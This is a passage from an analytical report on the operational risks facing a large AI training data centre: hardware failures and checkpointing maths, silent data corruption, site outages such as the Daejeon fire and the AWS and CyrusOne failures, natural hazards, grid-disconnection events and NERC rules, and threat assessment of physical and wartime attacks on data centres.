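The two five-minute results are probably too pessimistic for a new cluster. OPT ran on A100 chips, and *TrainMover* cites evidence that the newer H100 runs twice as long between failures. The last two rows are harder to reconcile because both come from Salpekar and colleagues. If failures rose in proportion to size, the rate on 32,000 GPUs would imply a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000, but they give 18 minutes and do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a cluster of that size has to span several buildings, which adds network equipment that can fail. For the example campus, 30 minutes is a fair central estimate, and a cautious planner would also check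 the budget at 18 minutes.

Average failure rates also obscure which machines fail unusually often. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, so the model's developers excluded them before large training runs. An operator who finds that a few servers cause many of the stops can cheaply lower the failure rate by retiring them.

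### How often to save a training run

Frequent saving reduces the work a job has to repeat after a failure, but it takes time from training. The Young-Daly rule gives the interval between saves that minimises the total time lost.

Let *s* be the time needed to save a checkpoint, *M* the average time between failures and *t* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share *s/t* of the time. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so it destroys *t*/2 of work on average. Failures come once every *M*, so repeated work takes up a share *t*/(2*M*). The total share lost is

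*s/t* + *t*/(2*M*).

The first term falls as *t* grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −*s/t*² + 1/(2*M*), equals zero, which gives

*t* = √(2*sM*).

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2*s/M*). This approximation works well when the time to save is much shorter than the time between failures.

Suppose the example campus has a failure every 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, and takes 6 seconds to save. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 6 × 1,800), or 147 seconds. The campus would lose about 8 per cent of its time, worth roughly $390,000 a day. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal training step takes about 20 seconds, so at that speed the campus would save after every seventh step.

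Because the loss varies with the square root of the failure rate, an error in the rate causes a proportionally smaller error in the loss. With a failure every 18 minutes the loss rises to 10.5 per cent, and with one every 50 minutes it falls to 6.3 per cent. If slow storage made each save take a minute instead of 6 seconds, the loss would be about 26 per cent. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the overhead of checkpoints at 12 to 43 per cent of training time at scale, but that does not fit Meta's 32,000-GPU job, which lost only 3 to 5 per cent of its time in total. At that job's failure rate, the rule with a 6-second save gives a loss of 3.6 per cent before counting restarts, so 6 seconds is a plausible figure for a well-run cluster.

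Restarting can take far more time than saving. Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart takes up to 10 minutes on about 100,000 GPUs, even after much work to shorten it. This is partly because the GPUs have to reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000. If the job fails every 18 minutes and restarting takes up 10 of them, only 44 per cent of the time is left for training, and some of that goes on repeating lost work. On the example campus, a 10-minute restart every half hour would take up a third of the time and cost $1.6 million a day.

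Meta addresses this by dividing the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others keep training. The returning group loads the latest checkpoint from its neighbours. It contributes nothing to that step's update but receives the combined update, so it ends the step in the same state as the others. In Meta's own test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised effective training time from 44 to 80 per cent. Meta found no significant harm to the finished model, but it tested this on only 256 GPUs and extrapolated.

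### Silent data corruption

Checkpoints protect a run from faults that stop it. Silent data corruption is harder to handle because the job continues with wrong results. Error-correcting codes catch many memory faults, but according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), some of the circuits that do the calculations have no such protection. Training also pushes chips to their limits and can activate defects that factory stress tests would probably miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

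The published rates include only corruption that someone noticed. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions over 54 days to it, and *LLM-PRISM* cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Scaled up to 100,000 chips, Meta's rate would be one event every day and a half, but the count is so small that the true rate could easily be half or twice that. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a finding that corruption affected about one in 1,000 of Meta's machines.

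Salpekar and colleagues list 37 interruptions under numerical errors and silent corruption, and they traced all of them to seven servers. If each server held eight GPUs, those seven make up about one server in 600, which is close to the older fleet figure. Because so few servers caused all the interruptions, the events are not independent. An operator who treated them as random and restarted the job each time would keep returning the same seven machines to service.

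At each training step, the accelerators combine their gradients (the calculated adjustments to the weights) and every accelerator applies the result. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites ByteDance's observation that a single corrupted gradient can therefore affect the whole model. Some errors produce an invalid number, which soon halts the job. Others persist for many steps and may lower the quality of the finished model. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta's engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause of such problems.

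Operators look for faulty machines before, during and after a run. Meta runs the same short training job repeatedly on individual servers with the same data. Healthy GPUs normally give slightly different results between runs because their fastest routines do not always add numbers in the same order, so the engineers turn those routines off. Every run should then produce an identical checkpoint, and a server whose checkpoint differs is suspect. During training, ByteDance watches for sudden fivefold jumps in the model's error or the size of its gradients, but this check detects corruption only after it has affected the run.

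Researchers are also trying to catch errors before they reach the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) tests a method that repeats certain calculations and reruns a step if something looks wrong. The method caught 71 per cent of injected errors in one model and 63 per cent in another, but only 41 to 43 per cent of those that altered just ten values. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At 20 seconds a step, that rate would mean only two or three unnecessary reruns a day. But the models had only about a billion weights or fewer, and injected errors may not resemble those that real chips produce.

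If an error goes unnoticed for days, the operator needs a checkpoint from before it began. A campus that saves every 2.4 minutes and quickly overwrites old checkpoints may have no clean copy left, so it should keep some older ones. These would also help after deliberate corruption.

### What surveys show about whole-site failures

Cluster logs rarely record the loss of a site, and Meta's tables have no row for human error, so they list a badly installed part under the part that failed. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators, asks about both. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that half of the 754 operators who answered had suffered an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74 per cent in 2020. About one in ten of those affected called their worst outage serious or severe. That is about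 5 per cent of all respondents over three years, or 1.7 per cent a year.

Forty-five per cent of respondents said power problems inside the site were the main cause of their most recent outage, down from 54 per cent a year earlier. Only 96 people answered this question, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points and chance could explain much of the fall. Among major power failures, the most common cause was a fault in the battery-backed supply. Uptime does not usually treat grid failure as a primary cause, because it expects a resilient site to have its own power. Networks came first when Uptime asked instead about the most common cause of any interruption to IT services.

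Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor, not a separate cause. Of 220 respondents, 92 per cent said it had contributed to their significant outages, with almost equal shares calling the contribution minor, moderate and major. The most common form, chosen by 59 per cent of those who described the errors, was staff not following procedures. These figures cannot be added to the shares for power or cooling, because the same outage can be counted in both, for example when a generator fails to start after careless maintenance.

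The survey has other weaknesses for this purpose. Respondents are anonymous, and their answers may vary with their jobs. Many work for organisations with several sites, so 1.7 per cent a year probably overstates the risk to a single site. But the report does not yet cover dedicated AI data centres. Donnellan and colleagues note that some large training sites were built quickly, with relatively little backup equipment, and may fail more often. The figure is best used as a starting point until an operator has its own records.

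### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs government computer systems from several sites. In September 2025, its Daejeon data centre had ageing lithium-ion batteries on the same floor as its servers, and a fire broke out while contractors were moving them to the basement as a precaution. A state audit a year later traced the fire to how the work was subcontracted. The original contractor had hired a second company, which passed the job to two unlicensed firms. Those firms started work without turning off the power to the battery rack (The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026)). The data centre had not checked their licences. Five months earlier, one of its officials had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security zone.

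Camera footage released by a member of parliament shows a spark above a battery shelf on the fifth floor at about 8:16 p.m. on 26 September, according to Batteries News' *NIRS data center battery spark triggers chain explosions in Daejeon government compound*. The footage is stronger evidence of where the first battery failed than Uptime Institute's *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (2025), which places the failure in the basement.

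The fire then spread from battery to battery and destroyed all 384 that remained, Batteries News reports. Using large amounts of water is one of the few effective ways to put out such a fire, but the centre's staff asked firefighters not to spray the equipment. The fire burned for almost 22 hours, according to ESS News' *South Korea hit by ‘digital Pearl Harbor’*. It hit 96 core systems and affected 647 government services, of which only 73 were working again by the following Monday afternoon (BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*).

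Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reports that other government data centres held copies of data, but services did not switch over to them immediately. Full recovery took 95 days, and hundreds of terabytes of data were permanently lost. The centre first estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, while the auditors, who included costs to society, estimated it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million.

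### The AWS failure in us-east-1

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, failed in northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 because of a software fault rather than an equipment fault. The company's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a bug in the system that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

One program in this system writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, put the plans into effect. One copy was running unusually slowly. After it checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, another copy applied an even newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote. The other copy then deleted the slow copy's outdated plan in a routine clean-up. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time this left DynamoDB's main regional address empty, and the automatic system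 could not repair it.

Engineers restored the address records by 2:25 a.m., but the failure had already spread. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers needs DynamoDB for its regular checks, and without them its claims on the servers had expired. When it tried to renew them all at once, the attempts timed out before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, which recovered at 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then left new servers without working connections. Automatic health checks wrongly marked some healthy equipment as faulty and took it out of service, until engineers turned off the automatic response at 9:36 a.m.

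AWS says the disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., fourteen and a half hours after it began. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside the company, gives a duration of more than 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. The original fault lasted less than three hours, so an estimate of the disruption based only on the time needed to fix that fault would have been far too low. Running three copies of the program in separate locations protected AWS against a fire or power cut at one location, but not against a bug in the program itself.

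Servers that were already running kept working, so a training job on rented machines could have continued as long as it did not rely on the failed services. But if one of its servers had broken that night, the job might have had to wait hours for a replacement.

### The cooling failure at CyrusOne

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, rents space in a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois. In late November 2025, staff and contractors preparing the site's cooling towers for freezing weather did not follow the standard draining procedure, according to CyrusOne's statement in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*. The cooling system became overloaded and the temperature rose.

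Carrier Management (2025) describes a confidential report, reviewed by Bloomberg, on the failure. The first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, and the heat eventually stopped the computers that ran the markets, halting trading for more than ten hours. Industry executives said that the site, which was about twenty years old, lacked automatic controls that could have overridden the mistakes. CME had a backup site near New York but decided against the complicated move there.

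CyrusOne then installed extra backup cooling (Dey, 2025, *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports*). More equipment would give staff more time to notice a mistake, but it would not stop them from making the same mistake on every cooling unit. Preventing that would require a better-enforced procedure or automatic controls.

### The cost of a site failure on the example campus

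The cost of a site failure depends more on its length than on its cause. At $200,000 an hour, an outage as long as CME's would cost the example campus about $2 million. If the campus stood idle for the 95 days that full recovery took in Daejeon, it would lose $456 million in computing time, not counting repairs. With a 1.7 per cent chance of a site failure each year, the expected annual loss is about $34,000 in the first case and $7.8 million in the second.

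Both figures are small beside the cost of everyday faults. Losing 8 per cent of its time to checkpoints and repeated work would cost the campus about $140 million a year, not counting restarts. An owner who wants to lose less computing time should therefore start with faster restarts and better screening of chips. Protection against a long site failure is still worth paying for, mainly because few companies could easily absorb a loss of $456 million in one year.

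## Estimating natural hazards and the loss of power, water and cables

Events that begin outside a campus, such as a flood, a hurricane or the failure of a public utility, can also leave it idle for weeks. A single site may never flood severely in its working life, so planners use records from the surrounding region and usually express them as return periods.

### Return periods

A river has a 1 per cent chance of a 1-in-100-year flood, or a larger one, in any single year. Despite the name, these floods do not come at regular intervals, and one this year does not make another next year any less likely.

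Suppose the owner plans to use the example campus for 15 years. The chance of avoiding the flood is 0.99 each year and 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, over all 15, so the chance of at least one flood is about 14 per cent. Over the same period, the chance is 54 per cent for a 1-in-20-year flood and 3 per cent for a 1-in-500-year flood. Risks from different hazards also accumulate. If the campus faces a flood, a windstorm and an earthquake, each independent and with a return period of 100 years, the chance of at least one in 15 years is 36 per cent.

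The return period covers all floods above a certain size, and their costs can differ greatly. Suppose a 1-in-100-year flood reaches the ground-floor switchgear and costs the campus $20 million, mostly for four idle days, while a 1-in-500-year flood fills the halls and costs $1 billion. Each year there is a 0.8 per cent chance of a flood between these two sizes and a 0.2 per cent chance of a larger one. If floods in the first group cost $20 million each and larger floods cost $1 billion each, the expected annual loss is $160,000 from the first group and $2 million from the larger floods. An owner who planned only for the 100-year flood would miss most of the expected loss.

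### Why past frequencies mislead

Records are often too short to establish how likely a rare flood is. A river has a 61 per cent chance of going 50 years without such a flood if the true chance is 1 per cent a year, and a 36 per cent chance if it is 2 per cent, so 50 years without one is weak evidence of which figure is right. Hydrologists have to extrapolate from smaller floods, and their answer depends partly on the curve they fit.

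Extrapolation also relies on the next 15 years resembling the past. Warmer air holds more water vapour, so the heaviest rain tends to get heavier as the climate warms. If the annual chance of the flood rose steadily from 1 to 2 per cent over the life of the campus, the chance of at least one would be 20 per cent instead of 14.

New roofs and roads upstream also change the odds, because they shed rain faster than fields do and the same storm can produce a higher flood. Records of financial losses are even harder to use, because losses rise when people build more in a storm's path, even if the weather stays the same. Losses among old buildings may also overstate the danger to a new one with a stronger roof and higher floors. An analyst should therefore estimate how often the hazard occurs separately from the damage it would do to the buildings now on the site.

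### A national assessment of US data centres

*AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) maps 2,660 US data centres of all kinds, not just AI sites, against six natural hazards and past power cuts. The hazard data come from FEMA's National Risk Index, which scores small areas called census tracts by expected annual loss, adjusted for each community's social vulnerability and resilience. The power cut data cover 2014 to 2022 and come from EAGLE-I, which records outages in most US counties at 15-minute intervals.

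They then ran a statistical test for clusters. A tract counts as a hot spot if it and its neighbours have high scores, and as a cold spot if they have low ones. The table shows how many of the 2,660 data centres are in each.

| Hazard | Data centres in hot spots | Data centres in cold spots |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 913 (34%) | 1,157 (43%) |
| Tornado | 793 (30%) | 713 (27%) |
| Earthquake | 765 (29%) | 439 (17%) |
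| Wildfire | 275 (10%) | 1,187 (45%) |
| River flooding | 259 (10%) | 652 (25%) |
| Coastal flooding | 251 (9%) | 1,198 (45%) |
| Number of power cuts | 502 (19%) | 448 (17%) |

Esparza and colleagues conclude that data centres are generally in cold spots. Their counts support this for hurricanes, wildfires and both kinds of flood, but not for tornadoes, earthquakes or the number of power cuts. Every region faces some hazard. The middle of the country, for example, has few hurricanes or earthquakes but more tornadoes and river floods.

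A second test identified places where a hazard coincides with frequent power cuts. It put 265 data centres in hot spots for hurricanes and power cuts together, and 263 in hot spots for tornadoes and power cuts. The figure of 765 for earthquakes and power cuts is doubtful, because every count in that column matches the column for earthquakes alone, which suggests a copying error.

The study also ranks 15 low-risk counties as candidates for new sites, with Koochiching in Minnesota first. None of them had a data centre. The ranking does not include grid capacity or fibre, and a shortage of either may explain why nobody has built there. Three of the 15 counties, in two different states, have exactly 538 recorded power cuts. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the number may be an estimate used to fill a gap in the data.

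These scores describe exposure, which is a poor guide to damage at a particular site. Two data centres in the same tract receive the same score even if one keeps its switchgear in the basement and the other keeps it two metres above the flood level. The index measures losses to the whole community, so a tract can score highly because it contains many expensive houses. The outage data is similarly limited because it covers whole counties and mostly reflects homes and shops on local lines, whereas a large campus usually connects directly to the high-voltage network.

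A hot spot is also a relative label and gives no annual probability. An owner could use the map to compare regions when choosing a site. But to put a flood in the risk register, the owner would need a local estimate of how often water reaches each depth and an engineer's estimate of what it would destroy at that depth.

### Services from outside the fence

A site that escapes a storm undamaged can still lose the services it buys from others. Electricity is the most urgent, and diesel generators can replace the grid only while they have fuel. At 180 MW, and assuming a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, the example campus would burn 45,000 litres an hour, or about 1.1 million litres a day. Supplying that much would take one 30,000-litre road tanker every 40 minutes.

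The owner of a training campus might reasonably decide not to run everything on diesel. If a checkpoint takes six seconds to save, a few minutes of battery power are enough to stop the run without losing work. The campus would then lose $4.8 million a day while idle but would need fuel only for essentials such as storage and security. A site that serves users has a stronger reason to keep running, unless another site can take over its traffic.

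Water is harder to store than diesel. Evaporating one litre removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a campus that released all 180 MW of its heat through cooling towers would evaporate 75 litres a second, or 6.5 million litres a day. Dry cooling systems need far less water, but they tend to use more electricity in hot weather, which makes the site more dependent on the grid.

A training run can continue without an outside network link if its data, checkpoints and control software are all on site, but losing the link at a serving site cuts off all its users. Many owners buy connections from two telecoms companies to guard against this, but the companies may run their cables through the same trench or over the same bridge, where one digger could cut both. The owner has to ask for maps to check that the routes are separate. Investigators cannot always tell whether a cable was cut by accident.

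The US military has similar problems on a larger scale. *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the department's independent advisory committee, the Defense Science Board, found that bases' dependence on civilian electricity, fuel, communications, transport and water had grown significantly since the end of the Cold War, as the department outsourced services to save money. The suppliers had also outsourced much of their own work, so the department had limited knowledge of how well the whole chain would survive an attack or a natural disaster.

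The board judged the electricity industry well organised, but found that the department had never told the industry which military functions needed power first after a long outage. The water industry consists of many separate systems and focuses more on safety than security. As cheap first steps, the board wanted the people responsible for each mission to tell the base commander which services they depended on. It also wanted each base to keep a named contact at every local utility, agree on priorities for restoring services and rehearse outages with the suppliers.

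An AI company could do the same. A utility that knows only that the example campus is a 180 MW customer might restore all of its power or none. If the company explains that 10 MW would protect the storage and keep the halls from overheating, the utility may be able to supply that much days earlier. The board was mainly concerned with attacks by hostile states, but these preparations would help just as much after an ice storm.

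### How data centres endanger the grid

Data centres depend on the grid, and the grid also depends on them. In July 2024 a minor fault in Virginia led data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid almost at once. *Incident Review*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), reconstructs the event. NERC sets reliability standards for the grid under the supervision of a federal regulator, FERC.

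At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a permanent fault. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so automatic switches disconnect the line and then try to reconnect it. The switches at each end of this line tried three times, first together and then separately, so there were six faults in 82 seconds, including the original one. The protection equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, as it should, but each time the voltage in the area briefly fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

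Data centres have backup systems that take over when the voltage drops. Most battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine usually stay off the grid until staff switch them back. Some sites also had controls that counted disturbances. Typically, after three in one minute, these controls moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand.

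About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at the third voltage drop, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. Data centres accounted for the entire loss of 1,500 MW, and their own controls, rather than the utility's, had disconnected them.

A sudden loss of demand leaves generators producing more power than customers are using, which raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. This time the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, barely above the normal 60, and the voltage at 7 per cent above normal. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise it. NERC concluded that the event had not threatened reliability but that larger ones might. Grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of power stations but not of so many customers, and NERC (2026) later acknowledged that their studies had not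 predicted such losses.

Apart from the arrester, the equipment worked as its designers intended. Each data centre protected its own machines, and an owner whose risk register covered only its own losses would have recorded the evening as a successful test of the backup power. The danger came from many sites in the same area using similar settings, which no single owner could see.

That danger grew quickly over the next two events. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states, lost about another 1,500 MW of demand in February 2025. On 22 July 2026 it lost about 3,800 MW, equivalent to 21 example campuses, after a mechanical failure on a 230-kilovolt line. This time the loss spread, because the first data centres to disconnect caused high voltage, which led a second group to disconnect. PJM gives the two waves as 2,970 and 1,099 MW, which add up to more than its total, so the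 exact sizes are uncertain. Operators restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

### What NERC has advised and required

NERC first responded in January 2025 by advising grid companies to study how much demand a fault could remove, take data centres into account when setting automatic reconnection, and agree on how quickly large customers may reconnect, since an uncontrolled reconnection can be as disruptive as the initial loss of demand.

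A formal alert followed in September 2025. NERC evaluated roughly 33,000 MW of operating data-centre load, and the replies showed that grid models could not predict how 77 per cent of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued in May at NERC's highest alert level, asks grid companies to collect each large computing site's battery settings, its fastest changes in demand and the conditions under which it would return to the grid. It also asks them to test new sites, where possible, at voltages 10 per cent above and below normal, to install fault recorders and to set up direct communication with site operators. A change of use, such as converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI training, should prompt a new review. NERC required companies only to acknowledge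 the alert and report on their progress, and they face no penalty for ignoring the recommended actions.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year, along with criteria for registering the data centres themselves (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). As of October, the draft standards would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

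This first set of standards was not expected to specify how severe a disturbance a site must ride through, meaning tolerate without disconnecting. Rather than wait for NERC's ride-through rules, which it expected in 2027, PJM (2026) filed a proposal with FERC on 16 November. New computing sites of 50 MW or more in its region would have to meet ride-through requirements before connecting, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says its proposed requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them.

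If the example campus were in Virginia, PJM's rules would apply to it. Its owner would have to check that the power supplies and cooling pumps could tolerate the required dips, then loosen any setting that disconnected the site too early. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-centre equipment and not single out one industry. The first point is fair, because a site that stays connected through a dip its pumps cannot tolerate could lose its cooling. But an owner who disconnects early to avoid this shifts some of the risk to everyone else on the grid.

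### When one storm removes every backup

Backups fail together if they depend on the same region. Suppose a hurricane brings down the lines to the example campus, which has enough diesel for two days. Flooded roads stop the fuel tankers, and the depot may have no electricity for its pumps. Repair crews go to hospitals and waterworks first. Technicians cannot reach the site, or have to look after their own homes. If the water company's pumps also stop, the cooling towers may run out of water while the generators are still powering them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that were supposed to be independent.

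Treating linked failures as independent can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose the campus has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing grid power for two weeks, and fuel suppliers have a 5 per cent chance of being unable to deliver during an ordinary two-week period. If the two were independent, the chance of both happening would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1 per cent a year. But if hurricanes cause most of the long power cuts, the chance that deliveries fail during such a cut might be 60 per cent. The chance of both happening is then 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2 per cent a year, twelve times as high. If the campus is idle for twelve days after its tanks run dry, the expected loss rises from about $58,000 to $690,000 a year.

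The 60 per cent is an assumption, but there is evidence that long power cuts often coincide with bad weather. Do and others, cited by Esparza and colleagues, found that 62.1 per cent of US power cuts lasting eight hours or more between 2018 and 2020 coincided with extreme weather. An analyst who estimates the reliability of fuel deliveries from all the days of the year will therefore be relying mostly on days without the extreme weather that often accompanies long power cuts. Delivery records from past hurricanes and ice storms in the region are better evidence, even if there are few of them.

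The cause of a power cut affects which backups still work. Saboteurs who destroyed a substation could cut power to the campus for as long as a hurricane could, but the roads would probably stay open, so fuel tankers could still get through. A second campus 50 kilometres away might be unaffected by the sabotage but lose power in the hurricane.

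## Rating physical attacks by states and saboteurs

A saboteur can black out a campus for as long as a hurricane can, but analysts can't assign sabotage a return period as they can for hurricanes, so they have to rely on evidence about the attackers. There was little such evidence for data centres until 2026, when military strikes on them became much more common.

### Intent, capability and targeting

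Analysts who follow NIST's guide rate each attacker's capability, intent and targeting. Capability covers weapons, skills and money. It changes slowly, and outsiders can often observe it, for example by noting how far a country's drones have flown. Intent, which can change overnight, covers what the attacker wants and how much it will risk. Targeting is the hardest to observe, because the evidence may be a stranger photographing a substation or a message that only an intelligence agency could intercept.

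A deliberate attack on a particular site requires some capability, some intent and some knowledge of the site. Suppose the example campus is in the American Midwest. A rival state with long-range missiles has ample capability and may have studied the site, but in peacetime it has little intent, because a strike could start a war. A resident who hates the campus may have strong intent and know the site well, but own only a rifle. Averaging the three ratings would give both attackers a middling score and hide the difference between them. The risk register is more useful if it has two entries for the rival state, one for peace and one for war.

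Defences also change the ratings, because attackers adapt to them. NIST calls this "threat shifting" and describes four forms. An attacker can wait for a better moment, pick a less protected target, commit more resources, or change weapon or route. Accidental hazards, such as hurricanes, do not respond to defences. Suppose saboteurs have a 2 per cent chance each year of disabling the switchgear inside the campus, and a new wall would stop all of them. If half of them would attack the utility's substation down the road instead, with the same chance of success, the wall lowers the risk to 1 per cent rather than to zero.

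### The Defense Department's rule for rival states

The Department of Defense has a simpler rule for attacks by "near-peer" adversaries, a term US officials generally use for China and Russia. Assessors rate the threat to an asset as high if intelligence shows such an adversary is actively targeting the asset, its base, the capability it provides or its supporting infrastructure. They rate the threat as significant if the adversary knows how important the asset is, or if its doctrine or history includes attacks on assets of that type or their supporting infrastructure. Otherwise, they use the level set by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

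The rule relies on facts analysts can find out, such as past attacks, so they do not have to guess what a rival privately wants. It works well only if some types of asset have a history of attack and others do not.

### The record before 2026

Sabotage of data centres used to be very rare. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, counts only five reported physical incidents of sabotage or equipment theft between 2006 and 2016. It also quotes Uptime Institute researchers warning that a lack of incidents can reflect successful security rather than a lack of credible threats. Some incidents may also have stayed secret. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the US think tank American Security Project, notes that companies have no general duty to report physical intrusions and rarely do.

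In the best-known American case, a Texan named Seth Pendley planned in 2021 to blow up an AWS data centre in Ashburn, Virginia, because he believed this would disable much of the internet. Someone who had read his posts on a militia forum alerted the FBI. Pendley then tried to obtain explosives from an undercover FBI employee, who gave him inert devices, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. He had strong intent and a specific target, but he lacked the means and exposed himself by looking for them.

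Attackers have had more success against the electricity grid. In April 2013, gunmen cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation in California and then shot at its transformers, disabling 17 of them. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers, some for days. Later that month, two men damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington, and one of them told investigators they had wanted to burgle a shop during the blackout. A data centre on those lines could have lost power even though it was not the target, so an operator has to rate threats to its suppliers as well as to itself.

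According to the American Security Project, protesters and anti-AI groups have recently thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment at US data centres. The think tank considers Americans more likely than foreign agents to carry out physical attacks on US sites.

Data centres have already been targets in wartime. Microsoft reported in 2022 that one of Russia's early cruise missile attacks on Ukraine was aimed at a government data centre.

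### Iran's strikes on AWS

Iran attacked AWS sites in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began their military campaign against it. According to the company's statement in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), drones struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there. The attacks also disrupted the sites' power. *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the attacks affected services including bank payments and ride-hailing apps.

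AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres that should fail independently. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE at once, along with one in Bahrain. A customer who kept copies in two UAE zones could therefore have lost access to both. AWS advised its Bahrain customers to move elsewhere, and most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. In July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reports this claim without independent confirmation.

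On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, in The Times of Israel, quotes the company's statement that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Neither region was fully working by then, 198 days after the first strikes. A stoppage of that length would cost the example campus $950 million in lost computing, about twice the loss from a 95-day stoppage, which is how long full recovery took after the Daejeon fire.

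### Russia and Ukraine

Russian forces began striking Ukrainian data centres and other digital infrastructure in mid-September 2026, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On 23 September, one of these strikes destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a web-hosting company. Only about one in 20 of its customers noticed, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*.

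Most public information about the other targets comes from Russia's defence ministry, which gives a military reason for nearly every strike. CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists nine sites, including a mobile operator's office, the De Novo data centre in Kyiv and a data centre in Dnipro that drones hit on 2 December. The ministry says that Ukraine used De Novo to process intelligence, and that another site, New-Telco, carried the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic. Kommersant's *«Герани» поразили дата-центр и объекты энергетики на Украине* reports the ministry's claim that it struck an MKM Telecom data centre, and V102.ru's *ВС РФ поразили энергообъекты, цеха БПЛА и сухогруз в Чёрном море* reports a similar claim about a data centre in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv. Russian forces also attacked two high-voltage substations on the day of the Vyshhorod strike.

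TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that Ukraine began to strike back at Yandex on 8 October, when drones hit Sasovo, which housed two of the company's three supercomputers. The next day, drones hit Yandex's largest site, a 63 MW data centre at Grabtsevo in the Kaluga region. Fire Point, the Ukrainian maker of the drones used there, claimed to have disabled several of the site's modules. On 11 October, a third strike shut down the data centre in Vladimir that housed the remaining supercomputer. The attacks interrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Yandex eventually recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected customer data and lost the rest, which had no backups.

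On 14 October, drones reached a data centre in Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, calls it the country's biggest. Sberbank confirmed the attack but said all its services were working normally. Normal service is weak evidence that the data centre's defences worked, because the Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction.

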